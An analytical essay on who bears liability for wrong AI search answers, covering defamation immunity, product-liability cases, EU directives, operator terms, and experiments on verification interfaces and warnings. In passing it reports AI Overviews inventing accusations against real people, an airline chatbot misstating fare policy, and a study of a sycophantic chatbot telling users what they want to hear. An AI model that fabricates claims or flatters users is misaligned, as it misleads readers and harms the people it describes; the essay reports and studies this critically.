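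The argument against immunity starts from the statute's wording, which gives a company no protection for a statement it is responsible for creating even "in part". When an Overview invents a lawsuit, no other person provided that information, so a court could not attribute it to anyone else. In a 2023 hearing about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch of the US Supreme Court suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". His remark was not a ruling, and both sides could use it, because a faithful Overview could be described as digesting content.

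The gap that the Munich court identified would be even wider in the United States if Section 230 covered generated answers. In *O'Kroley*, a reader could open the page and find two accurate reports of two different cases. When an accusation is invented, the victim has no original author to sue, and a complaint would not oblige the engine's operator to correct it.

Removing immunity would also be less drastic than defenders of immunity suggest, because American claimants would still have to prove fault. OpenAI won *Walters* without relying on Section 230. The cost of defending such cases is a real concern, but a weak reason to protect a company that has received a specific complaint, can check the answer against its own sources, and leaves it unchanged.

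The case against immunity seems stronger for invented claims than for faithful summaries, which are harder to classify. If an Overview accurately attributes an accusation to a newspaper and links to the article, Google's role is close to that of a search engine. But if the Overview answers "yes" when a user asks whether a firm is a scam, it has added a judgment, even when every detail comes from other sources.

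A court could decide whether a generated answer is the search engine's own statement by checking whether the cited pages support it. That test would follow the wording of Section 230 fairly well, but judges would have to compare the answer with the pages before dismissing a case, which removes part of the benefit of immunity. Oddly, Google would also remain immune for the snippet that put O'Kroley's name beside a child abuse case, but not for a generated sentence that stated what many readers would have taken that snippet to mean.

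The Munich court considered, but did not need to decide on, a duty to check after a complaint. Such a duty would not require Google to review every answer in advance, and Google could leave an unfavourable claim in place if the evidence supported it. But engines write a new answer each time, so Google would have to block a false claim however it was worded. Eight days after the publishers' first complaint, it was still showing a similar text. People would also have to discover the answer before they could complain. The Aachen doctor learned of his from a colleague, and MacIsaac had a concert cancelled.

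## Who should bear the loss when a reader relies on a wrong answer?

At present, the reader usually bears the loss. Courts in the United States and the European Union have refused to treat wrong information in print as a defective product, and the operators of answer engines disclaim the accuracy of their answers. A new EU directive may help some readers who suffer physical injury, but it's unclear whether it covers wrong answers. There is a good case for moving the loss to the operator when it could have found the error by comparing the answer with the cited pages, but a weaker one when the answer accurately repeats a mistake in a cited page.

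### Why a reader's claim is weaker than a defamed firm's

Defamation law protects reputation, so a firm can sue over the false statement itself. The Munich publishers won an injunction without having to prove Google was at fault. Readers have no comparable right to correct information. To recover money, they generally have to show that the operator owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their loss.

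Causation is hard to prove because the reader's own decision comes between the answer and the harm, so the operator can argue that the reader would have done the same thing anyway or should have checked first. Engines also write a new answer each time, so a reader who didn't save a copy may be unable to prove what the answer was. An injunction is little use to someone who has already acted on the answer. Readers also accept the operator's terms by using the service, whereas a firm described in an answer may never have used it.

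### Mushrooms and horseradish

In 1988, two Americans went mushroom hunting with a book called *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. They cooked and ate what they picked, and both later needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the book's American publisher, alleging that the book gave misleading information about the deadliest species. They lost without a trial, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld that result in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991).

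Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect even if it took every possible care. The usual justification is that the businesses that make and sell dangerous goods can best bear the cost of accidents. The judges accepted this for tyres and insecticides but not for ideas, because they thought authors who faced liability without fault might stop sharing useful knowledge. The mushroom hunters suggested limiting strict liability to instructions for dangerous activities, but the judges didn't believe anyone could draw that line clearly.

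The negligence claim failed too, because a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of its books. Putnam did not have to print a warning either, because it would have had to investigate the text to know what to warn about.

The ruling leaves some room for a claim against an answer engine. Putnam neither wrote nor edited the book, whereas an operator's own model writes the answer. The judges also distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which American courts have treated as products. They compared a chart to a compass, and suggested that software might be similar if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. A court could compare an AI Overview about edible mushrooms to the compass if it focused on the program, or to the guidebook if it focused on the text.

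The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result thirty years later. On 31 December 2016, an Austrian newspaper mistakenly advised people with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the court held that the advice was a service and the newspaper was only its medium, so bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The ruling excluded strict liability for the publisher, the printer and the author, but national courts could still consider claims based on fault.

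### The airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline refused to refund the difference. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

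Moffatt won on a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. The tribunal found a duty of care because Moffatt was the airline's customer. Air Canada appeared to argue that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed to the page with the correct information, but did not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

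Schneier and Sanders see the case as a possible precedent for a duty of care over any chatbot that a company deploys. It's a weak precedent for search engines, both because a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts and because Air Canada was selling the tickets and describing its own policy. If Moffatt had got the same answer from Google, the airline would have made no false statement, and Google could have denied owing any duty to someone who had bought nothing from it. The tribunal's point about checking would also be weaker, because anyone has reason to trust an airline's page about its own fares over a search engine's summary of it, whereas Moffatt had no reason to trust one Air Canada page over another.

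### What the new EU directive changes

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set this start date by changing "after 9 December" in the published text to "after 8 December".

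The directive expressly defines software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use online. A company can be liable even if it supplies the software for free, which matters for search engines. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of loss. The table assumes that a court has found the answer engine defective.

| A wrong answer leads someone to | Kind of loss | Covered? |
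|---|---|---|
| Take a harmful dose of a medicine | Personal injury | Yes |
| Ruin their own sofa with the wrong cleaner | Damage to property | Yes |
| Delete family photographs | Destruction of data | Yes, unless they can restore them at no cost |
| Book a non-refundable room in the wrong town | Money only | No |
| Buy the wrong van for their company | Money only | No |
| Avoid a restaurant that is in fact open | The restaurant's lost income | No |

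Most everyday errors would probably fall in the bottom half of the table. Moffatt's case would have failed under this directive because the loss was purely financial.

For covered losses, the directive makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely and that proving it would be excessively difficult. Proof might be that difficult if the claimant would have to explain how an AI system works. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

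The 1985 rules still govern products already on the market, including existing answer engines. A software update brings a product under the new rules only if it is a "substantial modification", such as one that changes the product's purpose and increases the risk in a way the company had not foreseen. A new language model might qualify, but a routine update probably would not.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with other claims. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, it would have let courts presume that an AI system had caused the harm, unless the defendant showed otherwise, and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw it, citing "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall*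 (2025). The Commission formally withdrew it in October with *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). Readers who lose only money therefore still depend on each country's law on contracts and fault.

### Can an answer's content be a defect?

The directive's preamble says that "information is not, however, to be considered a product" and gives the contents of e-books and media files as examples. It also excludes services as such. An operator will argue that a generated answer is information, like the horseradish column, and that the reader has no claim under the directive regardless of the software's quality.

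The reader's best reply is that the engine is the defective product and the answer is only evidence of the defect. If a newspaper printed "minutes" and the engine changed this to "hours", the software performed badly. The preamble supports this argument in two places. It would keep a manufacturer liable for harm from a product designed so that it can develop unexpected behaviour. It also treats a navigation system's live traffic data as a component of the product, which implies that the quality of information can sometimes affect whether a product is safe.

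The operator could object that this argument would make the exclusion for information almost meaningless for any program that writes text. The objection is weaker if courts apply the argument only when the engine has altered or invented something. If the newspaper itself printed "hours" and the engine repeated it, the error is in the information, and the reader would have to show that software of this kind should have recognised a dangerous instruction. No court has had to choose between these readings, because the new rules do not yet apply.

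Even then, the reader would have to prove that the engine was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. An occasional wrong answer might not be enough, especially if people know that engines make mistakes.

### What operators tell readers about checking

Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) for the United States cover Search and give no warranty of accuracy. They generally tell people not to rely on Google's services for medical, legal or financial advice. They cap Google's liability at $200 or the fees paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. If a court enforced the cap, a person who had paid Google $200 or less in that period could recover at most 1% of $20,000 in medical bills. The limits do not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

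Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Americans use answers at their "sole risk" and "must evaluate Output for accuracy" before using it. The cap on OpenAI's liability is at least $100, and most disputes go to arbitration. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* include the same duty to evaluate. However, they also promise "reasonable skill and care", let people sue in their local courts and apply the $100 cap only to business use. The product is much the same in both places, so the difference presumably comes from the law.

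ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms* quotes terms that described Microsoft's chatbot as "for entertainment purposes only". Few people would guess this from using Copilot, which Microsoft also offers for work. The company has accepted that it needs to update the wording.

On-screen warnings are shorter. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025) shows that Google tested a larger notice under Overviews, with the words "Double-check important information". But Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that a *Guardian* investigation found no such disclaimer when people were first shown medical advice, although Google had said that Overviews would tell people when to consult an expert or verify the information.

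### Was the reader warned?

The argument for leaving the loss with readers is that they know what they will use an answer for. Google can't tell whether someone asking about a drug interaction is writing a novel or about to take both pills. Someone about to take the pills has far more reason to check the answer. If operators paid for every loss, such readers would have less reason to take care.

A general warning is still a poor basis for shifting the whole loss to the reader. It appears under right and wrong answers alike, so readers can't use it to decide which answers to check, and they can't check them all. In the car experiment, highlighting particular doubtful figures did lead people to ask again. A reader who ignored a specific warning like that would bear more responsibility than one who ignored a general one. Operators also offer answers as a way to avoid opening pages, which counted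 against Google in Munich.

Under the new directive, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and no contract can exclude the company's liability for losses that the directive covers. But a court may reduce compensation, even to nothing, if the reader was also at fault. A court might, for example, cut an award of €10,000 to €7,000 because the reader took an unfamiliar medicine without opening the cited page. A reduction would be harder to justify if the reader had opened the page and found the same mistake there.

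### Control and profit

Schneier and Sanders argue that a company should be responsible for its AI as it would be for its staff. A company that hired people to write summaries would be liable for their inaccuracies, and exempting software would reward the company for replacing those writers. Schneier and Sanders accept that this liability may make some AI services unprofitable.

Treating AI like a human writer works well for defamation, but it would leave a misled reader with a claim based on fault at best. The horseradish column and the mushroom guide both had human authors, and the injured readers had no strict liability claim in either case. Schneier and Sanders also mention doctors, but a doctor has a duty to a particular patient, and the hard question is whether a search engine has one to a stranger who types in a query.

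The operator's control over the answer is a better reason to make it bear the loss than the profit it earns. The operator decides whether to show an answer, which pages to use and how much checking to do first. In *Winter*, the judges noted that a publisher may take on responsibility for accuracy, and contrasted Putnam with a magazine that had examined a product and given it a seal of approval. Google's stated policy is to show an Overview only when it has high confidence in the answer's quality. This policy is not a guarantee, but it suggests that Google has judged the answer, which Putnam never did with its book.

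The operator's profit mainly shows that it can afford to cover the reader's loss. A large company can spread a $50,000 loss across millions of users, while the same loss could ruin one person. This is as much a reason for insurance as for liability, and it would apply equally to errors that no reasonable operator could have prevented.

### The page that published the error

A publisher that prints "hours" instead of "minutes" makes the original mistake, and correcting the page could fix the answer in every engine that uses it. If the publisher was careless, it seems fair for it to bear some of the loss. A person who plants a false page to deceive an engine deserves more blame.

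In other cases, the publisher is a poor choice to bear the loss. The satirist who recommended eating rocks wrote a joke for people who would recognise it. Other pages were correct when their authors wrote them. Publishers don't choose which sentence an engine will take from their pages, and they may lose visits because of the answer. Many would be hard to find or unable to pay. Where the new directive applies, an operator can't reduce what it owes an injured reader by blaming a third party, although national law may let it recover some of the money from that party afterwards.

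### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Another approach, common in the economics of law, puts the loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. If 100,000 people ask a question and each makes the two-minute check from the earlier example, at a cost of $0.67, the total is $67,000. When they all get the same answer, the operator can instead compare it with its sources once.

Readers who ask the same question may not get the same answer. In Xu and colleagues' audit, repeated queries almost never produced identical text. The table shows how much this matters. It uses a cost to the operator of $0.67 per answer for a human checker and an invented figure of one cent for software.

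| Different answers among 100,000 readers | Every reader checks | The operator's staff check each answer | The operator's software checks each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $67,000 | $0.67 | $0.01 |
| 1,000 | $67,000 | $670 | $10 |
| 100,000 | $67,000 | $67,000 | $1,000 |

If every answer is different, the operator saves nothing by having people check them, so its advantage depends on checking with software. That seems realistic, since the audit's software did the same task reliably. The operator also has the exact text its model used, which readers may not be able to find. Most readers would never spend the $0.67 on checking, so making them responsible would mostly mean that they suffer the errors. The $67,000 is therefore what checking would cost if readers did it, rather than a forecast of what they would spend.

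A second reply is that checking an answer against its sources won't catch every error. Comparing the answer with the newspaper would catch a change from "minutes" to "hours", but not a mistake that the newspaper had printed. To catch that, the operator would have to consult other pages or recognise that leaving horseradish on the skin for three hours might burn it. Sometimes the reader is better placed to spot the error, as when someone standing outside a museum can see that it is shut.

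The third reply is that strict liability could make operators withhold useful answers, as the judges in *Winter* feared authors would. An operator receives only a small part of an answer's value but would pay for all the harm. Suppose an answer earns the operator $0.02 and saves the reader time worth $0.60, and 1% of such answers are wrong.

| | Each error costs $20 | Each error costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
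| Value of the answer to both | $0.62 | $0.62 |
| Average harm per answer | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| Are people better off with the answer? | Yes | No |
| Operator that never pays for harm | Shows it | Shows it |
| Operator that always pays for harm | Withholds it | Withholds it |

In this example, neither extreme gives the operator the right incentive in both cases. The first rule lets it show an answer that does more harm than good, while the second makes it withhold one that would leave people better off. An operator could avoid the second problem by charging for answers, but few people would pay for an ordinary search.

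Liability for carelessness fits the example better. The operator would pay if it skipped a check that was worth its cost, or showed an answer whose likely harm clearly outweighed its value. It would usually bear the loss when an answer misstates its sources, because checking for this costs little. If the answer accurately repeats a source's error, the operator would bear the loss only if it had some reason to doubt the page, such as an earlier complaint or an obviously satirical site. Readers who ignored a specific warning would bear part of their own loss. The main difficulty is proof, since readers can't see what the operator checked. Courts hearing claims for financial loss would therefore also need powers to order disclosure like those in the new directive.

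### When the error harms someone else

Readers have even less reason to check when someone else would bear the loss. Suppose an Overview falsely reports that a restaurant has closed. A reader who goes elsewhere loses perhaps $1 in convenience, while the restaurant loses $20 in profit. If 9% of answers are wrong and a check catches 80% of errors, checking saves the reader $0.07 on average and saves the reader and the restaurant $1.51 combined. The check costs the reader $0.67, so it is worthwhile overall but not for the reader.

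Readers have a further reason not to check an answer that accuses someone. If they read that an online shop is a scam, they can protect themselves completely by shopping elsewhere, which is easier than finding out whether the claim is true. UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, describes an AI summary that named someone as the alleged murderer in a case they had only illustrated for a newspaper, and a reader who believed it would have lost nothing.

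Warnings and terms of service do little to protect the people a wrong answer is about. They never agreed to the terms, and telling readers to double-check doesn't give them a reason to do it for a stranger. The illustrator could complain only after the summary was published, though Google then corrected it quickly. Before it appeared, only Google could have compared the summary with the article, where the illustrator's name appeared as a credit.

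## When and where should an answer be shown, and in what form?

The best-supported design changes let readers compare an answer with its source text more quickly. Rewording answers and adding general warnings have had little effect in experiments, and some checking tools made people more confident without making them more accurate. Before choosing among these designs, an operator has to decide whether to show an answer at all, and then where on the page to put it.

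### Whether to answer

Google says it withholds AI Overviews on sensitive topics and when it lacks confidence in them, but outsiders can only infer its thresholds from which searches show one. In searches across seven countries in 2024, Li and Aral got an Overview for 51% of health queries but only 1% of queries that mentioned Covid. Google can evidently withhold Overviews across a whole subject.

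In their 2026 audit of AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues took the low rate of Overviews for political queries as a sign of "undisclosed editorial discretion". Phrasing may partly explain the low rate, because only 9.5% of queries that weren't questions produced an Overview, and trending political queries may often be just a name.

Google seems to decide whether to show some answers after its model has written them. *Auditing the Quality of Google's AI Overviews and Feature Snippets* (Bruns, 2025) summarises a talk by Hu on the audit of baby-care answers. Overviews and featured snippets contradicted each other in 33% of cases overall, but in 70% of cases where Google had generated an Overview and then hidden it, so the hidden answers were more doubtful than the rest. Google may hide an Overview because it conflicts with the snippet, or hard questions may cause both the conflict and Google's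 low confidence in the Overview.

A chatbot can also decline to answer a question when it lacks the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reports how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The figures below come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

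| Model | Share of these questions on which it guessed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |

A model that guesses often may also answer more questions correctly, so these are not overall error rates. But suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. A model that guesses on 59% of the other 30 gives about 18 wrong answers, while one that guesses on 4% gives about one. The ranking may change when a model can search the web, and a model that rarely guesses may withhold some answers that it would have got right.

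How sure an engine should be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *V* be what a right answer is worth to the reader compared with a list of links, *L* the loss from a wrong answer, and *p* the chance that the answer is right. Showing it helps on average when

p × V > (1 − p) × L, or p > L ÷ (V + L)

If a right answer saves $0.60 worth of time, as in the earlier example, the thresholds are as follows.

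| Loss from a wrong answer | How sure the engine should be |
|---|---|
| $1 | 62.5% |
| $20 | 97.1% |
| $100 | 99.4% |

A single confidence threshold for every subject would therefore be too strict for film times or too lenient for drug doses. The calculation assumes that people would otherwise find the right answer from the links, only more slowly, which isn't always true. In the medical experiment by Bink and colleagues, about a third of people who saw only links answered wrongly, so withholding a good answer can also leave people misinformed.

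### The liver-test summaries

In January 2026 Google removed some AI health summaries after an investigation by *The Guardian*. Experts described one case as "dangerous" and "alarming", according to *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026). Google had given misleading information about liver function tests, which could have falsely reassured people with serious liver disease. *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (Android Authority, 2026) reports that the summaries gave normal ranges but omitted that these vary with age, sex and ethnicity.

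Google removed AI Overviews for only two queries, which asked for the normal ranges for liver blood tests and liver function tests. Two days after the report, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that neither query still produced an Overview. But slightly reworded versions could still bring one up, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

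Google told reporters that it doesn't comment on individual removals but acts when summaries lack context. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Google removes some of its AI summaries*, Google also defended its sources and said its own clinicians assess disputed cases.

Blocking two phrases is a weak remedy because people word the same question in many ways. Blocking the whole subject, as Google seems to have done for Covid, would have caught the rewordings but also removed accurate answers about liver tests. Since the fault was missing context, the best remedy may have been to give the ranges by age and sex and tell readers to use the range printed on their own laboratory report.

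### Above the results, below them, or on request

Google puts most Overviews above the ordinary results, and in the experiment that hid Overviews, the ones in that position accounted for almost all the lost clicks. Position also mattered in Xu and colleagues' experiment on debated subjects, where a one-sided summary shifted attitudes less when it appeared in the middle of the page than at the top.

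Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested the effect of reading order more directly, using Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews. They asked 278 Americans to consider buying a friend a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some rubbish bags. For each product, participants read the description, then either the summary or a set of reviews, and then the other. They rated the product after each step. The researchers created negative summaries by reversing phrases in real ones, such as changing a camera's autofocus from "fast" to "slow".

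The summary influenced people more when they read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either order. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. They consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summary sometimes had a larger effect on their judgement. People who say they pay little attention to the summary may therefore be wrong.

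This is fairly good evidence for putting sources first, but the survey showed everyone both texts. On a results page, people might scroll past the links to reach an answer underneath, or never scroll far enough to see it. Product reviews are also easier to read than ten web pages.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes an experiment to compare showing the answer first with showing the evidence first. Researchers would assign people at random to one order and keep the verdict, the reasons and the access to sources the same. Later they would test everyone on new claims without the AI, to see whether either order had taught people to check for themselves. The protocol has no results yet. According to the paper, making people choose a source also doesn't prove that they read it.

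An engine could instead wait until the reader asks for an answer. This would take an extra click, and readers would know they had chosen a generated text. A stricter version would make them give their own answer first. *VArify* (2026) describes requiring a first judgement and adding deliberate delays as ways to make people reflect, but notes that neither helps them find an error. A reader who doesn't know what a normal liver result is would gain little from guessing first.

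### Links and supporting passages

Chatbots vary in how they show sources. When Ouyang and Narechania compared nine chatbots in July 2025, all nine put references within the text, six also used a sidebar, and two placed references before the answer. Five used numbers as markers. In their small user study, people hovered over references more than they clicked on them. A preview that shows only a web address gives these readers little to check the answer against, so it could show the supporting sentence instead.

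Giving each claim its own link makes the answer easier to check, but links also raise trust among people who never open them, so the benefit depends on the quality of the links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sources reduced overreliance on incorrect answers, and adds that broken or worthless links presumably would not.

Showing the evidence itself has produced better results than one would expect from links alone. *PageGuide* (2026) tested a browser extension that highlights relevant evidence on the web page, with 92 users who either verified information or followed instructions. *HANSEL* (2026) gave people interactive evidence for checking the work of web agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on websites). *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) put the most useful evidence sentences first, so that readers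 could stop once they had seen enough, and compared this with an ordinary selection of evidence.

| Experiment | Correct without the change | Correct with it | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PageGuide* | 65% | 77% | 73 seconds fell to 67 |
| *HANSEL* | 75.0% | 82.1% (not significant) | More efficient |
| Evidence ranking | 74% | 94% | 3.85 sentences fell to 2.48 |

In the *PageGuide* experiment, people saved time by confirming right answers faster, in 71 seconds instead of 82. They spent about as long as before on wrong answers but caught more of them.

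The *HANSEL* result is weaker than it looks. When the agent was wrong, people using the new interface reached the right answer only 67.9% of the time, up from 60.7% with the old one. These percentages are consistent with 56 trials for each version. If so, the gain was four answers.

Other tools helped people work faster but not better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested another interface for checking an agent's output. The interface had no meaningful effect on accuracy but raised confidence, most of all (an effect size of 0.85) among people who had accepted a wrong output as correct. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students each checked ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Highlights on the supporting facts made them faster but also more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right.

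*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking an AI's answer: passages retrieved from the source document, an explanation written by a language model, and the full document. Both passages and explanations saved time, but explanations made people rely more on the answer and miss more of its errors. This may be partly because a model's explanation can repeat the answer's mistake in fluent prose, while a passage from the source was written before the answer. For complicated questions, people may check answers more accurately with the full document, because a short passage can leave out a qualification.

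An answer engine could both paraphrase and quote, with its own wording in the answer and the original passage beside each claim. The main drawback is that the passages would take up too much space on a phone. AI Overviews contain about 13 claims on average, so a 40-word passage for each would add about 520 words. The engine could instead show a claim's passage only when the reader taps that claim, starting with the sentence that best answers the question.

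### Marking doubt and disagreement

In the car experiment, highlighting doubtful figures in red led many people to ask again. Li and Aral found a less encouraging result with real AI Overviews. Some participants saw only the low-confidence text highlighted, in orange, while others also saw high-confidence text highlighted in green. Highlighting made people less willing to trust or share the answers, whether the stated confidence was high or low. Perhaps any colour reminds readers that a machine is estimating. The experiment measured trust, not the detection of errors, so highlighting may still help people find mistakes, but the loss of trust gives operators a commercial reason to avoid it.

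Cautious wording seems less useful than highlighting. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measured whether the reasons that seven language models gave for their answers helped raters tell right answers from wrong ones. Rewriting the reasons in another style didn't help, and neither did matching their wording to the model's confidence. Most of the raters were language models, though a smaller study with people supported the method. Larger and more heavily trained models gave more accurate answers, but their errors were no easier to spot and sometimes harder.

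When sources disagree, an engine can show the disagreement. Google, for example, could have reported both opening years that Wikipedia gave for the Bob Marley museum instead of choosing one. But how the engine describes a disagreement matters. Wang and colleagues cite a study of social media threads by Govers and colleagues, in which AI summaries made polarised discussions look balanced. Showing what percentage of commenters agreed then made readers more likely to follow the majority. A count such as "seven of nine sources" could have the same effect, even if all seven had copied from one page. Naming the sources on each side would give readers a better basis for choosing.

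### General warnings

A general warning is easy for an operator to add, but there is little sign that it protects readers. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. Some saw a banner above the conversation throughout. A plain notice that they were talking to an AI had no measurable effect. More explicit banners, which described the sycophancy or its effects, slightly lowered trust in the chatbot (by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations) but had little effect on how far its advice swayed people.

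Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short texts on finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer at the top, at the end, in bold or not at all. The position made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. That measure is doubtful, since people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the bold one. In a written comment, one participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which raised their confidence in it.

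Warnings are also rare where they might matter most. In the baby-care audit, only 11% of answers contained any safeguard, such as a medical disclaimer.

### Correcting an answer

Some errors will get through any design, so an operator also needs a way to correct them. Google relies partly on thumbs up and thumbs down buttons for this. Publishers asked the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, to require a proper complaints process for answers that misattribute their work. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) rejects this process as more onerous than necessary, because Google might have to handle complaints from a sizeable fraction of several billion websites. The CMA thought the buttons gave Google useful information, though it conceded that publishers can't see what Google collects.

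The CMA's concern about volume is reasonable for minor misattributions but much weaker for serious factual errors. Users can't tell Google that a restaurant is open, or that a court case concerned someone else, with a thumbs down. With a better form, users would identify the wrong statement and give evidence of the error, and Google would handle claims about health, crime or a named business first.

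After a complaint, the operator can compare the answer with its sources, as the Munich court thought Google could. Grünecker advises operators to make sure they can trace each answer to the material it was based on, and to have procedures for correcting or suppressing wrong answers. Software can do much of the comparison and would catch an invented lawsuit. But it might have passed the liver-test ranges, which could match a source and still mislead, so someone who knows the subject needs to review complaints of that kind.

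A correction usually reaches only people who search later. An engine could also show it to people who have already read the wrong answer, the next time they search for the same subject. This would be most useful when people might still act on the error, as with a wrong voting deadline. It would miss people who had not signed in, and a notice about a past medical search could embarrass someone who shares a computer. None of the experiments described here tested such notices, so it is unclear how many readers would read and understand them.

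Complaints and audits would both be easier if operators logged each query, the exact answer, the passages the model received, the model's version and the time. A company of Google's size could probably store these records. If 41% of 5 trillion searches a year produced an answer, and each record took 10 kilobytes, the total would be about 20 petabytes. Privacy is the harder problem, because the log would show what people had asked. For audits, Google could keep a random sample of one answer in a million and remove anything that identified the user, which would still provide about 2 million records a year. For complaints, each answer could come with a link to a saved copy, which the reader could keep as proof.

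### What regulators require

Regulators have so far concentrated on attribution, risk assessment and transparency.

| Rule | What it requires of answers | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CMA publisher requirement | Clear and accurate attribution, a clear way to reach the source, and controls for publishers to withhold their pages | In force since 3 December 2026, with page-level controls due on 3 March 2027 |
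| CMA fair ranking requirement | Objective and non-discriminatory ranking, including in AI features | Imposed on 17 June 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | In force, with no published finding on AI Overviews in the sources described here |
| EU code on AI-generated content | Transparency, documentation and risk management | Published by June 2026, not binding |

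The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* contains the first of these rules. It covers answers Google shows to people in the UK and runs until October 2030 unless the CMA changes it. Stan (2026) reports in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google will offer the publisher controls worldwide.

One stated aim of the attribution rule is to let readers test whether an answer is true, but the CMA left the design to Google. Many publishers wanted "prominent" attribution or a minimum standard. The draft guidance referred to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer, but the CMA dropped the phrase after Google objected that it could have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable links. Dropping it was probably sensible, since a long list of sources could raise trust without making anything easier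 to check. A rule that readers must be able to see the supporting passage would have been more precise and more consistent with the experiments.

The CMA also removed a reference to publishing figures on factual accuracy. It reasoned that if only Google had to publish them, nobody could compare them with its rivals' figures. Google must still explain how it ensures and measures accuracy, so readers may learn its method but not its error rate. Requiring figures from every large engine would make comparison possible, but the CMA can impose these requirements only on firms it has designated as having strategic market status.

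The second rule also requires Google to be open about how it ranks results, according to the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026). The CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice* adds a way to settle disputes for publishers that Google has manually excluded from its index. This helps a site that has disappeared from search more than a business that an answer describes wrongly. The CMA is still analysing responses to a further proposal on user choice, according to its *Google's general search services* (2026) page.

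The Digital Services Act requires very large search engines to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. Pinsent Masons' *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny* reports that the European Commission asked Google and Microsoft's Bing about generative AI in 2024, with a deadline of 5 April. Google submitted a risk assessment for AI Overviews before launching them in Europe, and the Commission was reviewing it in August 2025, according to MLex's *Google's AI summaries are under DSA scrutiny, EU regulator says* (2025). In December, the European Parliament's research service still treated Google's compliance as an open question (EPRS, 2025).

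The Act could apply to any of the design choices above, because placement and wording affect risk, but outsiders can't tell what Google promised. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems, complained that the details of the assessment were "mysterious" and asked Google for data on how many people still visit websites after a search.

The EU code on marking AI-generated content is voluntary. Grünecker reads it as support for managing risks rather than treating operators as if they had written everything their models produce. Telling people that a machine wrote a text is worthwhile in itself, but a label alone is unlikely to make them check more, since the plain AI notice in the banner experiment had no measurable effect.

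### Does friction annoy people, and do they stop noticing it?

People use answer engines because they are quick, so if anything slows them down, they may switch to a rival or stop noticing it. There is some evidence that they might switch, since the explicit banners on the sycophantic chatbot made people slightly less likely to say they would return (by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations). An operator that warned its users effectively could lose some of them to one that didn't, which is an argument for applying the same rule to every engine.

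Agarwal and Sen's participants were about as satisfied with Google without AI Overviews as with them. This gives little reason to think that withholding doubtful answers would drive many people away.

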